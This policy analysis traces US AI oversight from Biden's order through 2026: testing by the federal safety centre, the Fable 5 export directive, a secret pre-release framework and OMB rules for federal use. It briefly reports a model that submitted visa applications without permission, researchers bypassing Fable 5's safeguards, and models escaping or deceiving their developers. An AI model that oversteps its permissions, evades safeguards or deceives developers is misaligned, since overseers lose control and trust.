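| Agriculture | Framework for AI in its benefit programmes, April 2024 | Guidance to the states and others that run the programmes |
| Labor | Guide to AI and equal employment for federal contractors, April 2024 | Guidance on duties contractors already had |
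| Housing and Urban Development | Two documents, on tenant screening and on housing advertisements, May 2024 | Guidance on the Fair Housing Act |
| Justice | Report on AI in criminal justice, December 2024 | Findings and recommendations |

The Justice Department had also convened the heads of federal civil-rights offices in January 2024, as the order required. The meeting helped agencies coordinate enforcement but did not change the law they enforced.

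The housing guidance explained how the Fair Housing Act applies when a landlord rejects applicants based on the results of screening software, and the Act's penalties applied with or without the guidance. The Labor Department's guide had a less secure legal basis, because some of the contractors' duties it explained came from a 1965 executive order, which a president could also revoke.

Agencies finished some binding rules on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but they had proposed them before Biden signed Order 14110. One required lenders to adopt quality controls for software that estimates home values, including controls to ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law. Another required healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to make decisions about patients. Both rules rested on statutes, and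 revoking the order left them in place. The healthcare providers had until May 2025 to comply, and the lending rule was to take effect that October.

The revocation did not by itself cancel any private company's legal duties under the civil-rights provisions. The strongest continuing duties were on federal agencies, and because they covered discrimination as well as safety, they were among civil-rights advocates' most valuable gains.

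| Strand | Whom it bound | Instrument | Penalty | Stage on 19 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model reporting | Companies that received the survey | Mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal | Companies had reported; quarterly rule not final |
| Reporting by cloud providers (also section 4.2) | Nobody yet | Proposed regulation under emergency economic powers | None yet | Not final |
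| Government use of AI | Federal agencies | OMB memoranda | No fine; pressure from OMB | Safeguards in force since 1 December, with extensions and waivers; most purchasing terms due in March |
| Civil rights | Federal officials assigned to act | The order's directives, carried out through guidance, plans and reports | None under the documents; separate penalties under existing law | Main documents published |

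## Frontier-model reporting and testing since the revocation

After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to require reports from frontier developers, but it kept the office that tested their models. For more than a year, that testing depended on developers' willingness to cooperate. In June 2026, the administration announced a voluntary review of the most capable models, issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

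### The institute that outlived the order

The AI Safety Institute operated under the Commerce Department's existing powers and survived the revocation. In February 2025, however, its parent agency, NIST, prepared to dismiss employees who were still on probation, which particularly threatened the institute because it was little more than a year old. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

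The centre got access to unreleased models by agreement. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in 2026. The institute saw this as a reason not to build anything new, since developers could give the centre a few weeks with any model that had materially new capabilities without a new law. Unlike the reporting duty, such a system depends on every important developer being willing to take part.

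By November 2026 the centre was in a weak position to do more. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also lost staff and changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), Trump had signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents.

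Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, which made it harder for outsiders to judge between these views. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

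The centre still makes some of its work public. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. DualChem and the draft show that the centre still works on measuring dangerous capabilities, including some other than hacking, but neither gives the public results for any particular model.

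### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the administration's change of mind about oversight to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In a letter of 13 May, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for a plan to deal with the large number of newly discovered flaws. They also wanted more "trusted defenders" to have controlled access to the models that found them.

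These requests were about patching software before criminals or foreign governments could attack it. They help explain why the order that followed focused on early access for defenders rather than on the developer reports central to Biden's order.

Politico published a leaked draft of the order on 22 May. The White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing but abruptly postponed it, according to Tech Policy Press. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allowed up to 30. The signed order also added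 the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations on the framework.

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to build a system with two parts. One is the classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

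- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer that planned to give banks and power companies a model on 1 September could give the government access from 2 August. Under the May draft, the government could have had access from 3 June. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does.

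The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Like Biden's order, the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but close observers disagreed about whether to believe this. A comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major win for officials who cared about safety and a loss for the faction around David Sacks, but also a mistake, because it prepared the way for licensing and kept the details classified. But the order named no statute that would support compulsory permits, and an essay in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose them without one.

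That prediction was reasonable for the order itself, but it did not account for officials being able to get much the same result under a different law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the fullest account.

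Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to prevent. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already perform them and that defenders did so routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

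The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the response. If other models had the same abilities, withdrawing two models did little to protect anyone. But a company whose safeguards have just failed has an obvious interest in describing the failure as minor. An independent test comparing Fable 5 with its rivals could have shown whether they had the same abilities. The Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, yet Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

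Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council pointed out that BIS explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, but negotiated these conditions privately and left the next company without guidance.

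Frontier-safety advocates might welcome most of those conditions. Some resemble what section 4.2 was meant to obtain from every large developer, but one company made these promises to settle one dispute. A competitor with an equally capable model has made no publicly known commitment of this kind.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical knowledge sent abroad. Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's computers. Users sent prompts and received answers over the internet, so the directive's legality depended on whether those exchanges counted as exports.

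The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sold semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters named specific customers, and applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

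Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its reasoning. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It did not say which of those uses the models made possible or why the ban should also cover everyone else. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

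Part of the letter relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if Anthropic gave a copy of the weights to a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa, it would probably have released the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering her questions is different, because she never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

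The department will probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, selling those answers resembles selling the technology.

The essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the possibility of such laborious copying has not been enough to make the program a release under the deemed-export rule. The comparison is persuasive, though distillation may be a more practical way of copying than reverse engineering. Even so, a rule meant to stop distillation would target customers who send suspicious numbers of queries, while the directive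 banned a Canadian who asked a single question. The directive was easiest to justify for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and much harder to justify for ordinary users.

Other legal routes also have problems. Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled goods, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden rule on the spread of AI technology, which Trump officials rescinded in May 2025. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" from them, and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

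Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Anthropic's models returned to the market eight days later, so a court had less reason to rule quickly on the legal theory. By then, the government had shown it could take a model off the market on a doubtful legal basis for long enough to matter commercially.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave a preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light".

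*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing. The government decides which models need review, influences who gets them first and tells the developer when it may go ahead. No single step creates a licence, but after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a developer had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

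The evidence of pressure on OpenAI is circumstantial, since the company may have had its own reasons to keep officials happy or to start with a small release. The argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives, because a system can work like licensing if developers routinely wait for approval, whatever the order that created it says about permits. The episode shows that the government could delay a release without using a formal power.

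The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that a president may sometimes need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It objects to a power without published standards, court review or any role for Congress. Some people in the industry had come to a similar view by late June and were "yearning" for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

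### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Excluding Chinese models makes some practical sense, since their developers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA before release. But the old reporting duty had no exception for American companies that planned to give their models away, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

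Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from outside the executive branch. The government soon released 132 pages. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), they revealed only a small part of the framework.

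*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the public still did not know in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to a few central documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce them despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's 30 October letter and attached index, in which officials withheld all 30 records they had found and said they could not release even parts of them.

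| Record | Date | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about cleared trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

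The list's first message about trusted partners dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview, more than a month before officials finished the framework, so they were evidently clearing early users of new models before they had agreed on written rules for doing so. The only record they identified on legal authority was a draft from before Trump signed the order, so they apparently found no later document explaining the legal basis of the finished framework. The search was limited because the NSA, which decides which models are covered, is not a defendant in the case.

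Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking test could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the government says it derived the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists. It is harder to justify keeping every sentence of a seven-page framework secret, including any about how long a review takes or how a developer can dispute its result. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart, and the public might never know. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

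Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed. Congress may get the framework sooner. The Democrats who take over both chambers in January have promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau and colleagues. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to requests from Congress, though the White House could still claim executive privilege.

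### A new duty to report incidents

Developers resumed reporting in October, in a different form. In September, after a series of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He then formed a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play.

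The administration moved beyond self-policing within a week. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, none of which went through. The next day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the force would require AI companies to disclose such incidents and fix them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that officials described the requirement as a national-security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

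This reporting duty is closer to what frontier-safety advocates wanted than anything in the June order. Officials could learn which kinds of system exceed their instructions, and how often, by collecting many reports of incidents such as a model filling in government forms without permission. But the duty applies only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. It carries no penalty, so compliance depends largely on the threat of other measures, which the withdrawal of Fable 5 made more credible.

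### The 2023 duty and the 2026 system compared

| | Reporting duty under Order 14110 | Voluntary framework of 2026 | Export-control directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published thresholds of computing power | Score on a classified hacking test; the NSA decides | Commerce's judgement, after a report that Fable 5's safeguards had failed |
| Obligation | Report training plans, security and test results | None on paper; up to 30 days' access for the government | Obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access |
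| Content of tests | Whatever the developer had run on biological weapons, cyberattacks, influencing events and self-replication | Government tests of advanced cyber capabilities | No formal test disclosed |
| Publicity | Rules public, reports confidential | Framework, tests and trusted partners secret | Private letter, published by Bloomberg |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, disputed | No statute named in the order | Export Control Reform Act, disputed |
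| Scope for appeal | A company could contest the demand in court; no court ruled on the legal basis | No right enforceable in court and no published appeal process | Apply for a licence or sue |

The difference in triggers matters most for models of unusual size or skill. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have had to report it under Biden's order, but the model would probably fall outside the 2026 framework if it were poor at hacking. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of Biden's interim threshold, would not have met that threshold even if a small amount of additional training then made it good at hacking. The NSA's test should identify such a model if the developer requests testing.

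Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, partly because later training can change what a model can do at little cost. Capability tests track danger more closely, but they require an existing model, so officials can't use them to assess one that a developer is still planning. The essay recommends using either measure only to decide which models need closer scrutiny, followed by broader tests and incident reports.

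Frontier-safety advocates have stronger federal oversight of cyberattack risks in 2026 than they had in 2023, because the government now runs its own tests and has shown that it can delay a release. Oversight of chemical and biological weapons risks has weakened, since the June order leaves them to the voluntary work of a centre with a budget of $10 million.

The June order does not cover loss of human control. The incident reports required since October cover part of it and would have included the visa applications, but they would not reveal a model that successfully deceives its developer.

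The published 2026 rules do not replace section 4.2's general questions about model-weight security and planned training. Answers about training plans would have given officials time to prepare for a new model. Officials might now first see the model 30 days before trusted partners do.

A bill introduced on 10 November would fill some of these gaps. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the NSA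 missed the deadline. This would protect companies from the open-ended delays they worry about under the present system, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

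## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Trump kept much more of Biden's rules for the government's own AI than of Biden's demands on frontier developers. OMB replaced both of Biden's memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, signed by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), set new rules for using AI. It replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024).

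In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vought nevertheless kept most of the safeguards in some form, but he removed several that mattered to people affected by a decision.

### Which systems need safeguards

Vought merged Young's two categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into a single category called "high-impact AI". Under both memos, whether a system is covered depends mainly on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Software that rejects job applicants by itself would qualify, unlike software that only formats the rejection letters.

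Each memo also lists AI uses that agencies must presume are subject to the safeguards. The presumption in M-24-10 applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while the one in M-25-21 applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. If a caseworker reads an applicant's file and an AI risk score before deciding, the score might significantly influence her decision without being a principal basis for it. The presumption would then apply under M-24-10 but perhaps not under M-25-21.

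Under either memo, an agency could exclude a listed use but had to publish a summary of its reasons. Young's memo left the decision to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who had to assess the particular system's risks in writing and report to OMB within 30 days. Vought's memo lets another suitable official make the decision, with written notice to the Chief AI Officer.

His list is also shorter. It keeps policing, biometric identification, immigration, health care, federal employment and benefits, but leaves out election systems, emotion detection, student monitoring and child-protection decisions. A use missing from the list can still qualify under the general definition, which mentions education and housing, but the agency has to decide that itself.

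### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality and risks, with attention to underserved communities | Purpose, data quality and effects on rights and privacy; also costs, and a signature from the official accepting the risk | Kept, with a new emphasis |
| Testing before use | In realistic conditions; no use unless tests show benefits and adequate control of risks | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, plus a plan to reduce risks | Kept, in less detail |
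| Independent review | By an office or board with no direct part in development | By someone in the agency with no part in development | Kept |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and fresh tests at least yearly | Continuous, with "periodic" human review where feasible | Weakened |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Discrimination checks | Compare performance across demographic groups, look for proxies, reduce harmful disparities | Describe data on protected classes, watch for breaches of civil-rights law, plan to reduce unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
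| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, and notice to people using an affected service | Inventory entry | Weakened |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Not required | Removed |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Largely removed |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" | Kept, with a looser condition |
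| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Waivers | Written risk assessment and public summary | Same | Kept |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions | Added |

Biden's safeguards had been in force since 1 December 2024, but Vought's M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document the new ones. That probably let an agency run an existing high-impact system without the new safeguards until 3 April 2026. Agencies that had met the 2024 deadline had already done most of the work, so the delay mainly helped those that had not.

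The conditions for a waiver did not change, but the exemption for pilots is new. Young had encouraged agencies to use pilots in the last stages of testing, but she exempted only vendor evaluations and controlled tests, not trials on the public. Vought exempts any pilot of "limited scale and duration" that the Chief AI Officer has certified and tracks centrally. The agency must let people opt in or out when possible and still apply the safeguards where practicable. Vought set no maximum number of people or months, so an agency might consider a six-month trial in one city limited even though the people affected might disagree.

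### A suspended benefit payment

Suppose a federal agency pays disability benefits and buys software that scores every claim for signs of fraud. When a score passes a set level, the agency suspends the payment until an investigator can look at the case. One claimant has recently moved in with a cousin who also receives benefits. The software treats two claims from one address as suspicious, and her payments stop. (If a state ran the programme with federal money, neither memo would bind it.)

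Both memos list the detection of fraud against government services. Because a high score stops the payment automatically, the score is clearly a principal basis for the decision, and the safeguards apply under either memo. If an investigator reviewed each score before suspending anyone, the agency would have more room under M-25-21 to argue that the safeguards did not apply, although human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category under that memo.

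The agency must test the software under both memos, but only M-24-10 expressly required it to compare results between groups. Suppose the software checks 20,000 honest claimants, half from each of two ethnic groups. It wrongly flags 200 people in the first group and 600 in the second, where relatives more often share a home. The overall error rate is 4%, which the agency might accept. M-24-10 required the agency to examine the groups separately, which would have revealed error rates of 2% and 6%. The agency also had to check whether a detail such as a shared address was acting as a proxy for ethnicity, and then reduce the disparity if it was harmful. Under M-25-21, the agency could rely on the overall rate unless it thought the difference might violate civil-rights law, and Trump's order on disparate impact discourages officials from reaching that conclusion.

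The claimant would also learn less under M-25-21 than under M-24-10. M-24-10 required the agency to notify her if its use of AI had led to an adverse decision, and Young gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. The agency could delay the notice during an active law-enforcement investigation, and it did not have to disclose her score or the formula. Under M-25-21, other laws may still require a letter telling her that her payments have stopped and how to appeal, but the memo does not require the letter to mention AI.

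She could ask for human review under both memos, but she could use it better if she were told that software had flagged her. She could then ask what triggered the flag and show that she and her cousin keep separate households. Without notice, she might send new medical records to prove a disability that nobody had questioned.

The loss of the opt-out would not affect her, because Young had exempted fraud detection from it. The pilot exemption could matter a great deal, because M-25-21 would no longer guarantee her a review if the agency certified the system as a pilot. An agency looking for fraud also has a reason to say that it cannot let people opt out of the pilot. She could not sue under either memo.

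### What agencies ask of vendors

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they often depend on vendors for the information they need to carry out these checks. Biden's purchasing rules were M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). Vought replaced them with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025).

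Vought kept the terms that protect the government as a customer. Agencies must be able to test a product regularly, using data the vendor has not seen, and must avoid dependence on one supplier. Contracts must support the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Vought added a preference for American-made products.

M-25-22 dropped several more specific terms. Where appropriate, M-24-18 had required contracts to make vendors supply the results of discrimination tests, with details of the demographic groups tested. Vendors also had to disclose serious AI incidents, within 72 hours or on a timetable suited to their severity, and to help with notices and appeals when the agency needed it. In the benefits example, the agency could have used these terms to get the software's error rates for each group. It can still ask for them under M-25-22, but OMB no longer tells it to.

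Frontier-safety advocates also lost out when Vought dropped Young's list of AI risks. Young had required vendors of general-purpose generative AI to document their red-team tests, and encouraged agencies to ask for results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. The same list included "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", so one contract could have served both frontier-safety and civil-rights advocates.

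Most of M-24-18's terms had applied to new contracts for only eleven days when it was replaced, though agencies were supposed to have made contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI comply by December 2024. The new purchasing rules covered contracts advertised from 30 September 2025, which left a gap of almost six months.

### Continuity or weaker protection

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), published a month after the memos, found the continuity between the administrations "more striking than the change". Vought had kept the Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories and basic method of managing risk, so agencies' spending on experts and procedures would not be wasted.

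The Federation of American Scientists was more worried. In *Who Governs Government AI* (2026), Langevin argued that the government had moved from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. She also expected agencies' extra discretion to make protection uneven, because small agencies often lack the staff to design their own procedures.

Both analyses misstate what changed. Langevin describes the new standard for waivers as more permissive, though the wording did not change. Brookings treats the public disclosure of waivers as new, but Young had already required it. It also calls the ban on training commercial models with non-public government data new, though M-24-18 had recommended one.

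With those corrections, Brookings describes well how agencies organise the work, and Langevin is more accurate about what a claimant can expect. An official who filled in impact assessments in 2024 would recognise the 2025 version. But the disability claimant no longer has a right to be told about the software, and nobody has to check whether it makes more mistakes about people like her.

The continuity had legal as well as political causes. The 2020 law on AI in government still required OMB to guide agencies, and the annual inventories rest partly on another statute, the Advancing American AI Act, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Trump could therefore rewrite the details but not abandon the subject, whereas he could drop the frontier reporting duty entirely. Neither statute preserved the individual notices or the comparisons between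 groups.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls the memos "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures. Their value therefore depends heavily on what agencies do with them.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies published most of their plans for following M-25-21 in September and October 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that the plans varied widely in how they handled high-impact uses. Langevin reports that Homeland Security had a detailed waiver process with annual re-evaluation. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body in the criminal justice system, was still writing its policy. The Labor Department had an impact-assessment form, but the completed assessments did not appear to be public.

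When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it reported or published by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
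| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had no active uses that broke the rules |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses; gave no information about appeals for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use; removed the label from another |
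| Energy | Removed the label from both deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not sort uses by risk |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no update |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other department, published the most complete response, and at least a few agencies withdrew systems. But some of the departments whose AI can do the most harm to individuals, including Homeland Security and Justice, gave the public no way to tell whether they had complied.

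The General Services Administration promised in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* a directive that would safeguard individual rights and liberties, "especially concerning high-impact AI". According to Langevin, the agency has a safety team that reviews potential high-impact uses, but readers of its public inventory could not tell which uses those were.

Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. A completed inventory field shows that someone recorded a test or review, but not whether it was done well. An outside auditor would need the underlying assessments to judge that, especially for the systems that agencies reclassified shortly before the deadline.

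Langevin cites earlier evidence of this problem, a 2023 study of federal AI governance that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions agencies were supposed to take. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024 and that it was "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling to report progress.

### Counting high-impact uses

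The government's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among them. That is about a quarter more than the 351 uses agencies listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, but such uses fell from roughly 16% to 12% of the total.

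Some of the fall in the high-impact share comes from a change in what NASA counts, so not all of it is evidence that agencies are applying the safeguards more narrowly. NASA's total rose from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to include research projects, and only one of them is high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%.

Agencies also listed 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. If they had kept the label on all 110, the high-impact share would have been about 15%, close to the 2024 figure. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified dropping the label by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the phrase could confuse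 some officials and give others a loophole.

The criticism is fair, but it applies to Biden's memo too, because Young used the same phrase in her definitions. Vought also put the phrase in the presumption and made it easier to rule a use out. Some of the 110 decisions may be sensible. The two uses the Energy Department reclassified were Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and many office tools of that sort aren't used to make decisions about people.

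Waivers have been rare. One of the few FedScoop found was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a tool that the Energy Department did not consider high-impact anyway. Waivers may be rare because agencies are following the rules, or because agencies that find a safeguard inconvenient would rather drop the high-impact label, which removes every safeguard at once, than ask their Chief AI Officers to waive one.

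The inventories have become less informative in places. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that the consolidated 2025 release had less detail. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but remained concentrated in a few large agencies, and recommended greater transparency. Langevin's concern about small agencies is reasonable, but the large agencies' use of AI affects more people.

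### Immigration enforcement and Medicare

Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify in law-enforcement operations to photograph people and try to confirm their identities by comparing biometric data with a database. The department classes the app as high-impact, so M-25-21 requires testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. By mid-April 2026 the department had not published an update showing whether the app met those requirements. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up".

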